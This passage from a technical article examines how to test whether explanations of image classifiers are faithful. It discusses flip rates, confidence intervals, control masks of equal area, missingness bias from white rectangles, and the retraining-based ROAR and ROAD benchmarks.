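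Converting logits to probabilities also makes the size of the drop depend on how far c led before the region was covered. With only two classes, the probability of c is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the lead of c over the other class in logits. Suppose that covering a region always reduces this lead by 2. If the lead falls from 6 to 4, the probability falls from 0.998 to 0.982, a drop of less than 0.02. If it falls from 1 to −1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27, a drop of 0.46, and the prediction flips. The second drop is about thirty times the first, although the region contributed equally to the lead in both cases.

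Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, found this problem in programs that detect faked videos. When a detector was good at recognising a certain kind of fake, its scores were close to 1 and hiding parts of the image barely changed them. As a result, an initial deletion analysis ranked the explanations in the opposite order to every other measure. Biswas then divided each image into 64 squares, removed them one at a time, and checked whether squares that the heatmap ranked higher also caused larger changes in the score. This comparison uses only the order of the changes within an image, so their size doesn't matter. With the new measure, explanations were more faithful for the kinds of fakes that the detector recognised well (a correlation of 0.94 across 20 kinds). The method needs an importance value for every square, so it can test heatmaps but not explanations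 written as sentences.

A simpler correction is to divide each drop by the starting probability. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a study of explanations for programs that recognise poultry diseases from sound, includes such a measure, called average drop. For the three invented images, dividing gives 0.64, 0.47 and 0.20, so image A now scores higher than image B. But dividing hardly helps with saturated predictions, since a fall from 0.998 to 0.982 is still under 2%. Average drop also counts every increase in probability as zero. If an alteration raises the probability by 0.1 in half of the images and lowers it by 0.1 in the rest, the plain mean drop is zero, but the version that ignores increases is positive. Random fluctuations alone can therefore produce a positive score.

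Flip rates are safer than mean probability drops for comparing networks, because multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number changes its probabilities but not its ranking of the classes. In the example where the lead fell from 1 to −1, halving all logits reduces the drop from 0.46 to 0.24, but the prediction still flips. Two networks can therefore rank the classes identically for every image and still have very different mean drops, because one gives more extreme probabilities. However, flip rates discard all information about predictions that weaken without changing.

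It helps to report both the flip rate and the average drop in probability, along with the drop among images that did not flip, because the overall average can hide a split between large and negligible effects. *On Thin Ice* (Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues, 2025) did this for a program that finds seals in aerial photographs. It counted a flip when the program's confidence in a seal fell below 0.5, so no rival class was involved. Blurring parts of the seals flipped 21.33% of cases and lowered confidence by 0.27 on average, but by only 0.07 where there was no flip. These figures imply that the program lost nearly all its confidence in the flipped cases, and that hardly any photographs had a drop near 0.27.

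### The 2024 results

Wojciechowski and colleagues report flip rates and mean drops for explanations from three systems, all applied to the same ResNet18.

| System | Covering: flip rate | Covering: mean drop | Highlighting: flip rate | Highlighting: mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 system | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| NLX-GPT | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Show, Attend and Tell | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

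The 2024 system has the best value in every column. Within each test, the three systems rank in the same order by class flips as by probability drops.

The absolute values are less impressive than the ranking. When annotators kept only what the 2024 system's text cited, the prediction still changed in two thirds of the images. Covering what a caption mentioned changed half of the predictions, although the captioning program had no information about the classifier. Some of the changes behind the 88% figure may also be due to something other than a faithful explanation, such as the size of the covered area.

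Comparing the two mean drops for each system gives a clearer result. If both tests used the same images, subtracting one drop from the other cancels the starting probabilities. The difference is then how much higher the class's mean probability was with only the cited region visible than with only the rest of the image visible. For the 2024 system, it is 0.46 − 0.26 = 0.20, in favour of the cited region. It is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 for NLX-GPT and −0.12 for the captions, so in both cases the uncited parts of the image supported the prediction better than the cited parts.

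This is good evidence for the 2024 system, but region size could explain some of it. The short texts of the two older systems probably led to smaller regions, which leave more of the photograph visible, and a larger visible area usually contains more evidence for any class.

### Images that flipped both ways

The two flip rates of the 2024 system imply that many images must have flipped in both tests. Imagine 100 images that went through both. Covering flipped 88 of them and left 12 unchanged. Highlighting flipped 66, and at most 12 of these can be among the images that covering left unchanged. The other 54 or more flipped both ways. In general, the share is at least the sum of the two flip rates minus one:

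0.88 + 0.66 − 1 = 0.54

It can't exceed the smaller of the two rates, 0.66. The same reasoning limits the share of images that passed both tests, that is, images whose prediction changed when the cited region was hidden and stayed the same when only that region was visible.

| System | Flipped both ways | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 system | 54–66% | 22–34% |
| NLX-GPT | 44–60% | 0–16% |
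| Show, Attend and Tell | 30–50% | 0–20% |

Even in the least favourable case, the 2024 system passed both tests more often than either of the others could have, but it did so for at most about a third of the images. Wojciechowski and colleagues do not say whether both tests used the same images. If the images were different but drawn at random from the same collection, these limits would still hold approximately.

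An explanation may be perfectly faithful even if the class flips both when the cited region is covered and when everything else is covered. The classifier may need both the water and the mountains to predict "lakeside", in which case a region containing only the water is necessary but not sufficient. This is likely when an explanation cites a lot, because the limit on the covered area can leave some of it out of the region. An explanation that correctly named one of the network's reasons but omitted another would have the same effect.

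A flip might also have a less favourable cause. White rectangles might disturb the classifier wherever they are, or the prediction might have been so uncertain that almost any alteration would change it, as with image C. The flip rates don't show which cause was responsible. The paper does not report the starting probabilities or the leads over the nearest rival class, which would help to identify the uncertain predictions.

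The classifier's low accuracy gives some reason to suspect that its predictions were uncertain. It reached 41.4%, whereas PyTorch lists 69.758% for the standard version of the same network, ResNet18. The network's design therefore doesn't explain the low figure, and neither do Wojciechowski and colleagues. A network that is wrong this often probably gives its top classes similar probabilities on many images, so small changes in those probabilities can easily change the predicted class.

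However, networks can also be confidently wrong, and the results rule out the most extreme version of this suspicion. No drop can exceed the starting probability, so a mean drop of 0.46 requires a mean starting probability of at least 0.46, and the images can't all have been like image C. The classifier's low accuracy matters most for comparisons with other studies, because the same explanations might well produce fewer flips with a better classifier. It matters less for comparing the three systems with each other, since they all explained the same classifier.

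### How certain the flip rates are

These results are hard to judge because the paper doesn't report the number of images, the area the annotators covered, or any test of statistical significance for the covering and highlighting results. Its abstract calls the explanations "significantly more plausible and faithful than baselines", but the significance tests in its appendix concern only the human ratings of the texts. A separate experiment on how explanations respond to noise used 500 images from ten classes, but nothing indicates that annotators covered that many by hand.

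All six flip rates are multiples of 0.02, which is consistent with a test on 50 images. If every rate comes from the same number of images, that number is at least 50, because no smaller number gives all six values after rounding, but it could be 100 or more. The same kind of check shows a discrepancy in the seal study, which mentions 76 test images but reports flip rates of 97.33%, 80.00% and 21.33%, corresponding to 73, 60 and 16 out of 75.

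If there were 50 images, the flip rate in the sample could differ noticeably from the rate for all the images it might have included. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of many repeated samples.

The usual textbook formula does not achieve this. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that for a true rate of 0.5 and a sample of 40, its supposed 95% interval includes the true rate only 91.9% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same kind of error in simulated tests of language models, with 92.5% at a sample size of 100. The textbook formula also gives an interval of zero width when every image flips, as if no uncertainty remained. Both papers recommend the Wilson interval as one of the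 better alternatives for small samples. For an observed rate r in n images, its ends are

[r + z²/(2n) ± z √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²) )] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For r = 0.88 and n = 50, this gives 0.853 ± 0.091, or about 0.76 to 0.94. The intervals for all six flip rates would be:

| System | Covering | Interval if n = 50 | Highlighting | Interval if n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
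| 2024 system | 0.88 | 0.76–0.94 | 0.66 | 0.52–0.78 |
| NLX-GPT | 0.60 | 0.46–0.72 | 0.84 | 0.71–0.92 |
| Show, Attend and Tell | 0.50 | 0.37–0.63 | 0.80 | 0.67–0.89 |

In the covering test, the 2024 system's interval lies entirely above the other two, so chance in the selection of 50 images does not explain its lead well. In the highlighting test, its interval overlaps both of the others. With 500 images, the interval for 0.88 would shrink to 0.85–0.91.

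A difference between systems may be real even if their intervals overlap, especially if all three systems explained the same images. In that case, one should compare the results image by image, as Bowyer and colleagues explain for language models. Only images on which two systems disagree then help show which is better. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one.

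With 50 images in the covering test, the 2024 system would have 44 flips and NLX-GPT 30. The number of images that flipped for only one system can't be determined from the published rates, but it must lie between two extremes. At one, 14 images flipped only for the 2024 system and none only for NLX-GPT. At the other, the counts were 20 and 6. If each of these images were equally likely to favour either system, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 0 would occur about once in 8,000 tests, and one at least as uneven as 20 to 6 about once in 107. The 2024 system's advantage would therefore be statistically significant however the flips were distributed.

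The highlighting test, where fewer flips are better, is less conclusive. The 2024 system would have 33 flips and NLX-GPT 42. The images on which the two systems' results differ could split 9–0 in favour of the 2024 system, which is very unlikely to be chance (a probability of 0.004), or as closely as 17–8, which could easily be chance (0.11). When the 2024 system is compared with the captions, which would have 40 flips, the probability could be anywhere from 0.016 to 0.25. Publishing the result for each image would settle the question.

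The mean drops alone aren't enough to calculate an interval, which also requires the spread of the individual drops. If the drops had a standard deviation of 0.3, a mean from 50 images would be uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction. All of these calculations account for chance in which images the researchers picked, but not for the variation that would arise if different annotators had drawn the rectangles.

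## How much change would covering any region cause?

The ResNet18 of the 2024 study changed its predictions easily. To find out how stable their explanations were, Wojciechowski and colleagues added random noise to 500 photographs, 50 from each of ten classes, and classified them again. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the noisy version of an image x is

noisy image = clip(x + iε)

Here i is the intensity of the noise, and ε is drawn separately for each value from a standard normal distribution. The clip function sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. At an intensity of 0.2, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 ends up between 0.3 and 0.7 about two thirds of the time. A person would normally still recognise the picture.

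This noise flipped 81% of the predictions and lowered the probability of the original class by 0.255 on average. Weaker noise, at an intensity of 0.05, caused fewer changes. Covering the regions that the new explanations cited flipped 88% of predictions, only seven percentage points more than the stronger noise.

The comparison is rough because noise alters the whole picture, whereas the annotators left at least half of each photograph intact, and the two experiments may have used different images. White rectangles in random places might flip far fewer than 81% of the predictions. Still, the noise had nothing to do with any explanation, so a high flip rate from this classifier is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. The probability drops differ more than the flip rates, at 0.46 for covering and 0.255 for noise. In many of the noise flips, another class probably already had nearly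 as high a probability as the predicted one.

Wojciechowski and colleagues also ran their explanation system again on the covered images. On average, 78% of the neurons it selected were different (the median was 90%). Some of this change follows directly from the flipped predictions, because the system selects neurons for whichever class the network now predicts. Placing the same rectangles elsewhere might have changed just as many of the selected neurons, but nobody tested this.

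Both results need a control mask, which is a covered region chosen without the explanation. *ERASER* used random words. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tests heatmaps by gradually deleting pixels and averaging the class's probability during the deletion, so lower scores are better. Grad-CAM's heatmaps scored 0.486 on a ResNet and 0.544 on a DenseNet. Removing pixels in random order scored 0.498 and 0.508, so these heatmaps were no better than chance. A different method, rollout, scored 0.221, compared with 0.480 for random order.

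### The area problem

An explanation that cites more things leads annotators to mark more of the image. Covering a larger region removes more evidence, so the classifier's prediction flips more often. In the test that keeps only the marked region, a larger region leaves more evidence, so the prediction flips less often. A longer explanation can therefore score better on both tests without being more faithful.

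Suppose every part of an image contributes equally to a prediction, so that the probability of the class is 0.9 times the visible share of the image. An annotator marks 15% of the image after reading a short explanation and 45% after reading a long one. Neither explanation contains information about the classifier.

| Text | Region marked | Drop when covered | Drop when only the region is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
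| Short | 15% | 0.135 | 0.765 |
| Long | 45% | 0.405 | 0.495 |

The long text scores better in both columns. In 2024, the new system's texts were several times as long as those of the two older systems, so the size of the covered area could explain part of its lead.

Studies of heatmaps can avoid the problem by covering the same area for every method. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, covered the 5% of pixels ranked highest by each of six methods, five established and one new. On a ResNet-50, the mean drop in probability was between 0.134 and 0.141 for every method, and none of the established methods differed significantly from the new one. This remedy doesn't work for explanations written as sentences, because a sentence that cites a lake, for example, picks out the whole lake without ranking its pixels.

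The 2024 instructions partly address this question by limiting the region to half the image, which stops annotators from covering nearly everything when a text contains the phrase "throughout the image". The limit also makes the comparison between the two tests more informative. If every part of the image contributed equally to the prediction, a region of up to half the image could not support it better than the rest does, so the drop from covering the region could not exceed the drop from highlighting it. For the 2024 system, the drop was 0.46 from covering and 0.26 from highlighting, which a difference in area alone could not produce if the evidence were spread evenly.

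In real photographs, however, the evidence is often concentrated in one object. A region covering 45% of the image is more likely to include that object than one covering 15%, even if the annotator places both carelessly. The limit also allows regions of very different sizes. An annotator working from a caption might cover 10% of the image, while another working from a list of ten features might cover 50%.

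The limit also does not hold strictly once the photograph has been cropped. Wojciechowski and colleagues state it only for covering, and if it did not apply to highlighting, an annotator could have kept almost the whole picture visible for a text that cites objects "throughout the entire image". Reporting the mean marked area for each system and test would show how serious these problems are.

### Regions that people mark without an explanation

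Dadras and colleagues had experts mark the parts of photographs that explain composition labels such as "diagonal". They also trained a ResNet-50 to assign these labels and tested how covering those parts affected it. They replaced each region with the photograph's mean colour and recorded how far the label's logit fell. The classifier gives each label a separate probability, so a photograph can have several labels. A flip means a label's probability falls from above 0.5 to below it.

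| What they covered | Share of image | Logit drop | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions the experts marked | 0.28 | 2.03 | 0.21 |
| Random masks | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Masks built from edges | 0.32 | 2.25 | 0.23 |
| Segments closest to the experts' regions | 0.17 | 1.31 | 0.14 |
| Segments where the label's evidence usually lies | 0.39 | 1.75 | 0.19 |
| Full image | 1.00 | 4.08 | 0.76 |

A drop of 2.03 logits would lower a probability of 0.95 to 0.71, a substantial change, but not enough to change the predicted class. A drop of 0.38 would lower it only to 0.93. Blurring the regions instead of filling them roughly halved the drops.

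The experts saw neither an explanation nor the classifier's output. They marked the regions they thought the label referred to, and covering those regions lowered the logit more than five times as much as covering random regions of equal area. So an annotator in the covering test who ignored the explanation and covered whatever the class name brought to mind might also change many predictions.

An effect this large may not even require human judgement. The masks built from edges lowered the logit slightly more than the experts' regions did, but they were also somewhat larger, and the two kinds of mask had about the same effect relative to their area. They overlapped only partly, with a Dice score of 0.45. Some of the experts' success may therefore come from covering detailed parts of the picture, which people tend to find important and networks tend to use.

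Area also complicates the two rows about segments, which are candidate regions produced by a program that divides up a photograph. For one row, Dadras and colleagues picked up to three segments that together matched the experts' regions as closely as possible. For the other, they picked three that matched where the evidence for that label usually lies. The second set of segments agreed less well with the experts (a Dice score of 0.41 against 0.67), but covering them lowered the logit more. Dadras and colleagues count this as evidence that the regions people select and the regions that affect a classifier are not interchangeable.

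However, the second set of segments covered 39% of the image and the first only 17%, so the difference in area alone may explain the result. The conclusion may still be right, because masks predicted by a trained network lowered the logit by 2.80 while covering 32% of the image, only slightly more than the experts' regions covered.

### The controlled effect

Subtracting the change that a control mask causes gives the controlled effect:

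controlled effect = change when the cited region is covered − change when a control mask of equal area is covered

For the experts' regions, this difference is 2.031 − 0.375 = 1.656, or about 1.66 logits. For flips, it is 0.210 − 0.035 = 0.175. In the highlighting test, the order of subtraction is reversed because a small change is good.

The figure of 1.66 probably overstates how much the region's location mattered, because the random masks seem to have consisted of scattered pixels. Dadras and colleagues describe them this way elsewhere in the paper, and the deletion results are consistent with that description. If random pixels cover a fraction a of the image, they should cover the same fraction of the experts' region. When that region also has area a, the expected Dice score is 2a²/(2a) = a. The reported mean Dice score is 0.2827, which equals the mean area to four decimal places. Solid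 patches in random places would be unlikely to match so closely.

A solid patch can hide an object completely, but scattered gaps leave most objects recognisable because the pixels around each gap still show what is there. The 1.66 logits therefore combine the effect of covering the right place with the effect of covering it solidly. In a test with rectangles, an experimenter can avoid this by moving the annotator's rectangles to random positions while keeping their number, size and shape. One random position may hide the main object, but classifying another image takes very little compute, so the experimenter can easily average over many positions.

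A large cited region causes another difficulty, because a random mask usually hides part of it too. If the mask and the region each take up half of the image, the mask hides half of the region on average. Subtracting the mask's effect then removes some of the effect that the subtraction was meant to isolate. The experimenter could forbid any overlap, but if the cited region is exactly half of the image, the only mask of equal area left is the other half, and covering that half is the same as running the highlighting test.

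Flip rates also can't show much difference between covering cited regions and covering random ones when the classifier is unstable. If random rectangles flipped 81% of the predictions, as the noise did, covering the regions cited by a perfect explanation could raise the flip rate by at most 19 percentage points. Probability drops or logits are more useful for such a classifier.

*Interventional Analysis of Evidence Faithfulness in Generative Cloud Removal* (2026), a study of programs that reconstruct the ground beneath clouds in satellite images, offers a good model for reporting the result. It replaces 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the evidence with material from another scene, starting either with the parts ranked most important or with random ones. It then averages the loss of quality over the four levels and gives a confidence interval for the difference between the two orders. The interval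 is calculated by resampling the test cases many times, keeping both results for each case together. Some images are easier to disrupt than others, whatever one covers, and the pairing cancels that variation out.

### Three controls for the covering test

Random masks of equal area show how much change comes from the rectangles themselves, the amount of the picture they hide, and the instability of the classifier. *AnswerMap* (2026) applies a similar test to models that answer questions about images. It deletes the region that supposedly determined an answer, asks the question again, and checks whether the answer changes more often than it does when a random region of the same size is deleted. If the two rates are similar, the explanation has not identified a region that matters more than others.

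Comparison with random masks can't rule out that annotators cover prominent objects regardless of the text. An easy extra check is to cover the centre of the image, where photographers often put their subject. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) includes such a control for programs that recognise AI-generated pictures. On fully synthetic images, deleting the centre changed the logit slightly less than deleting a random region. That is plausible for this task, since traces of an image generator can be anywhere in a picture. For a classifier of everyday objects, covering the centre would probably change the output more than covering a random region, which would make it a stricter control.

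**Regions marked from the class name alone** control for the annotators' own knowledge. Another group of people sees the photograph and the predicted class, but no explanation, and covers an equal area where they think the evidence for the prediction is. If covering the original regions changes the classifier's output more, the extra change must come from something other than knowing the class.

This control would be especially useful for the 2024 comparison. The new system's texts named the class the ResNet18 had predicted, whereas NLX-GPT's texts sometimes named a different class and the captions named none. Unless all annotators also saw the prediction, those reading the new system's texts had an advantage unrelated to how faithfully the texts described the network.

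*CanopyFormer* (2026), a study of a program that maps forest cover, has a control based on the same idea. It divides each image into 64 patches and removes them in one of three orders: by how much attention the program pays to them, at random, or by how much forest they contain. For a version trained to direct its attention towards forest, removing the quarter of patches with the most attention lowered the forest score by 12.1%, while removing a random quarter lowered it by 33.0%. Removing the quarter with the most forest lowered the score by an amount between these two. The attention map was therefore a poor guide to what the score depended on, even though it showed well where the forest was.

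In the version without that training, removing forest first had a much larger effect than following the attention map, which did about as well as random order. A control based on the class can therefore be harder or easier to beat than a random one, depending on the model, so it makes sense to run both. The effect in the first version may have been weak because the attention fell on the interior of forests, where neighbouring patches support the same prediction, but the study did not test this.

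An explanation that fails to beat the class-name control may still be faithful. If a network recognises clocks by their faces, a faithful explanation cites the clock face, and so would anyone who knew only the class. The control is more informative when the network uses something unexpected, as with the network that detects cows by the grass they stand on. People given only the class name would cover the cow, while people given a faithful explanation would cover the grass. The ResNet18's many wrong predictions are useful for the same reason.

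**Regions marked from a different explanation** test whether the content of the text matters or only its form. The simplest way to get them is to shuffle the explanations among photographs with the same predicted class. Annotators then receive a text with the right class name, the usual style and about the usual length, but with details from another picture. If covering the regions they mark changes as many predictions as covering the original regions does, the details about the particular photograph had no measurable effect.

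The 2024 explanations might have trouble with this control. Wojciechowski and colleagues compared texts using BLEU, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 100. Explanations of the same image before and after the stronger noise scored 31, and explanations of images from different classes scored 26. The researchers rightly take the 26 as a sign of variety, but the two scores also show that adding noise to an image changed the wording of its explanation almost as much as switching to an image from another class. Explanations of different images within one class may be more alike than those from different classes.

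Original and shuffled texts could give similar results even when the explanations are faithful. If a network recognises every lakeside by water at the bottom, a faithful explanation of one lakeside also fits most others. The control works better on photographs with different layouts, where an annotator following a shuffled text would cover the wrong region.

Another method's explanation can also serve as the control, to test whether any sensible description of the picture would do as well. The captions were used this way in 2024. Covering the regions cited by the new system's explanations flipped the prediction 38 percentage points more often than covering those cited by the captions, and lowered the probability by a further 0.20. These are the closest published figures to a controlled effect, but the captions were also much shorter and named no class. A fairer comparison would give both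 texts the same opening sentence, the same number of cited things, and the same marked area.

An even stricter comparison would be to cover the region cited for the runner-up class in the same photograph. Williamson and colleagues compared the top 5% of pixels in heatmaps for the most probable and second most probable classes. On the ResNet-50, they found no evidence that the typical overlap was below one half for four of the five established methods. If covering the runner-up's region lowers the probability of the top class as much as covering the top class's own region does, the runner-up's region may be evidence for both classes, like the blue bodies of the two similar birds.

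## White rectangles as unfamiliar inputs

Covering the water in a lakeside photograph removes the water and adds a flat white shape with four straight edges. An experimenter who wants to know whether the classifier relied on the water needs to measure only the effect of removing it, but the classifier also processes the new shape, and its output doesn't show how much each change contributed. Control masks of equal area don't separate the two effects, because they also hide part of the image and add a new shape.

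For a network trained on ImageNet, a photograph of a lake with a block of pure white in the middle is an out-of-distribution input, meaning an image unlike those in the training data. ImageNet's photographs contain white rectangles, such as envelopes, road signs and window blinds, but these have shading and texture and belong to the scene. Training does not determine how the network should respond to the covered image.

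### From the rectangle's edges to the class scores

Before a ResNet18 processes a photograph, software usually subtracts ImageNet's average value for each colour channel and divides by the standard deviation. For red, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average is 0.485 and the standard deviation is 0.229, so white becomes (1 − 0.485)/0.229 = 2.25, black becomes −2.12, and the average red becomes 0.

The network's first filters compute weighted sums of these values over small squares, and many of them detect edges. The simplest kind subtracts the value on its left from the value on its right, so it gives zero inside any uniform area. It gives 0.1/0.229 = 0.44 between neighbouring pixels of 0.4 and 0.5, a faint edge such as a ripple on water. It gives 2.25, about five times as much, between an average pixel and a white rectangle, along the rectangle's whole side. Other filters respond to brightness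 itself and are active across the entire white area.

Later layers combine these responses to detect larger patterns, such as corners, grids and panels. Just before computing the logits, a ResNet18 averages each filter's last activation map over its 49 positions. A response to the rectangle raises this average just as a response to a real object would, which changes the score of every class that depends on that filter.

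A rectangle in the average colour has a milder effect than a white one. Its values are all zero after rescaling, so it adds nothing to the first layer's weighted sums, and networks of this type already pad the margins of every image with zeros. It still creates an edge wherever the surrounding picture is darker or lighter than average, and an ordinary network has never learned that a grey patch means missing information.

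### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues measured how blanked regions affect predictions. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and tested a ResNet-50 as they blacked out more and more squares. For comparison they used a vision transformer, which converts each square into a list of numbers (a token) with a record of its position, then processes the tokens as a set. An experimenter can leave out the tokens of the hidden squares without putting anything in their place.

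The ResNet-50 soon changed its predictions, even when the first squares blacked out were those a heatmap ranked as least important. With half of the squares blacked out at random, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new predictions had little connection in meaning to the original ones. The transformer kept its prediction much longer, and when the prediction did change, it was usually to a related class, such as sea slug for the flatworm.

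They also ran a similar test, hiding the squares ranked highest by each of four explanations. Three came from LIME, the explanation method: one for the network under test, one for a network of the same design trained from a different random start, and one for the other type of network. The fourth was random. On the ResNet-50, hiding the squares changed the predictions at roughly the same rate for all four explanations. On the transformer, hiding the squares from its own explanation changed the most predictions, and hiding those from the random one changed few. A test that blanks out regions can therefore fail to distinguish a good explanation from a random one because of how the network responds to blanks.

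These results apply only partly to the 2024 study. Jain and colleagues found the same bias in a ResNet-18, and also when they replaced black with the average colour or random colours. But the bias was weaker for very large squares, and the 2024 annotators drew a few large rectangles, which look much less like a crossword than dozens of small black squares do. Jain and colleagues tested white only in a separate check of eight fill colours, where LIME's explanations of the ResNet-50 agreed across colours hardly more than random explanations would.

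A simple way to look for missingness bias in a covering test is to list the classes that the covered images flipped to. If photographs of lakes, birds and clocks all became "envelope", the rectangles would be the likely cause. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use a measure that expresses such a shift as one number. Let p(c) be the share of unaltered images that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) the share after masking:

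missingness bias = Σ_c q(c) log( q(c) / p(c) )

If a model predicts "tumor" for 50% of scans before masking and 10% after, the bias is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) = 0.37, using natural logarithms. The bias is zero if the shares stay the same. This would also happen if masking turned every "tumor" into "healthy" and vice versa, provided both were equally common, so a low value doesn't show that the individual predictions are right.

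Sridhar and colleagues found the bias in a vision transformer trained on brain scans. When they blacked out patches away from a tumour, the prediction changed to "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. Transformers can therefore show the bias when an experimenter blackens patches instead of dropping their tokens. However, Jain and colleagues had found that even blackened patches affected a transformer much less than a ResNet.

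The 2026 paper also offers a cheap correction. It leaves the network alone and passes its logits z through a linear formula:

corrected logits = Wz + b

An algorithm chooses the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the network's prediction for the unaltered one. On medical images, texts and tables, this often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining the whole network did. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial distortion of the outputs that can be corrected without changing the network's internal representations.

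That may be true for tasks with few classes, but they did not try the correction on ImageNet, where W would have a million entries. They warn that with so many classes the correction may fit its training examples without helping on new images, and suggest rescaling and shifting each logit separately, which would need 2,000 numbers. The correction might also remove some of the effect that the covering test should measure, because it is trained on randomly masked images to restore the original class even when the mask hides the real evidence for it.

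### Retraining on covered images

Another remedy is to make covered images familiar to the network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. In every training and test image, ROAR replaces the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. The further the new network's accuracy falls below that of a network trained on the original images, the better the heatmap.

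Hooker and colleagues' main evidence that retraining matters comes from replacing pixels at random. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still contained most of the information needed, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar look of the images, even though the fill was arithmetically neutral.

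They also built an artificial task with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the answer. The worst possible ranking placed the other 12 first. Removing those 12 should not have reduced accuracy, but it fell quickly when the model was not retrained. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

Hooker and colleagues take this as support for retraining, but it also shows a weakness of the method, because the information retraining finds in the data may differ from what the original model used. All 16 inputs contained the same noise at different strengths, so a model fitted to this task generally uses the 12 "uninformative" inputs to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model's accuracy fell because it did depend on those 12 inputs, while the retrained model found another way to cancel the noise.

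Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the explanations. Suppose a classifier recognises lakesides by the water. A network retrained on photographs with the water covered could learn to recognise them by the mountains, and its accuracy might barely fall even though "water" was a faithful explanation of the original classifier. Retraining also can't test an individual explanation, and for ImageNet the annotators would have to cover regions in more than a million training images by hand.

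Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, avoid the second network by training a single ResNet-18 on masked and unmasked versions of each image from the start. They fill the hidden parts with random noise that has the same average and spread as the image's own pixels. Images covered with the same kind of noise during a test would then be more familiar to the network, but this doesn't help with testing a classifier that has already been trained.

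The form of a mask affects the score even with retraining. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) hid parts of bird photographs in two ways that used no information about any network, and then retrained.

| Share of image hidden | Accuracy with scattered pixels hidden | Accuracy with one random rectangle hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
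| 90% | 0.62 | 0.05 |

The rectangle does more damage because even a retrained network can't reconstruct a bird's head from the sky around it. Song and colleagues then blurred various heatmaps. Blurring makes the masks more solid but can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

The order may be reversed for an ordinary network. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) suggests that randomly placed gaps can confuse such a network more than orderly ones, because the pattern of the gaps itself adds information. Both results are further reasons to give control masks the same shapes as the annotators' rectangles.

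### What a mask's shape can reveal

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a further problem with retraining. For example, a network might have to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a gap on the object's side, and a retrained network can give the right answer from the position of the gap alone. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR wrongly gives the heatmap a poor score.

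In practice, the shape of a mask can reveal a lot about an image's class. A ResNet-18 trained on mask shapes alone, without any of the original pixels, reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The masks came from one heatmap method. Accuracy with the full images was 85%.

Their solution, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the gaps hard to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their smoothness.

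With a fixed fill colour and retraining, eight heatmap methods ranked by removing the most important pixels first had an unrelated ranking when the least important were removed first (correlation −0.01). With the new fill, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.61. The rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, which cut computing time by about 99%.

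Song and colleagues object that ROAD still gives solid masks better scores, since blurring the heatmaps improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons. A more basic limit for covering tests is that averaging neighbours works well for scattered pixels, but inside a large rectangle it can only blend colours inwards from the border. Half a lake would become a smooth smear, which is less striking than a white block but still not something cameras produce.

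An ordinary classifier could not have learned which gaps go with which classes, so this kind of leak matters much less in the covering test than in ROAR. But a mask that follows an object's outline leaves the object's silhouette in the picture, which a network may recognise. Rectangles hide the outline, but they also hide some of the surroundings.

### Familiar inputs as a condition of faithfulness

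Hooker and colleagues argued that without retraining, nobody can tell whether accuracy falls because information is missing or because the images look unfamiliar. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply that there is no such ambiguity for a single trained model, because replacing part of the input caused the change in output. They argue that a model trained on covered images would be a different model.

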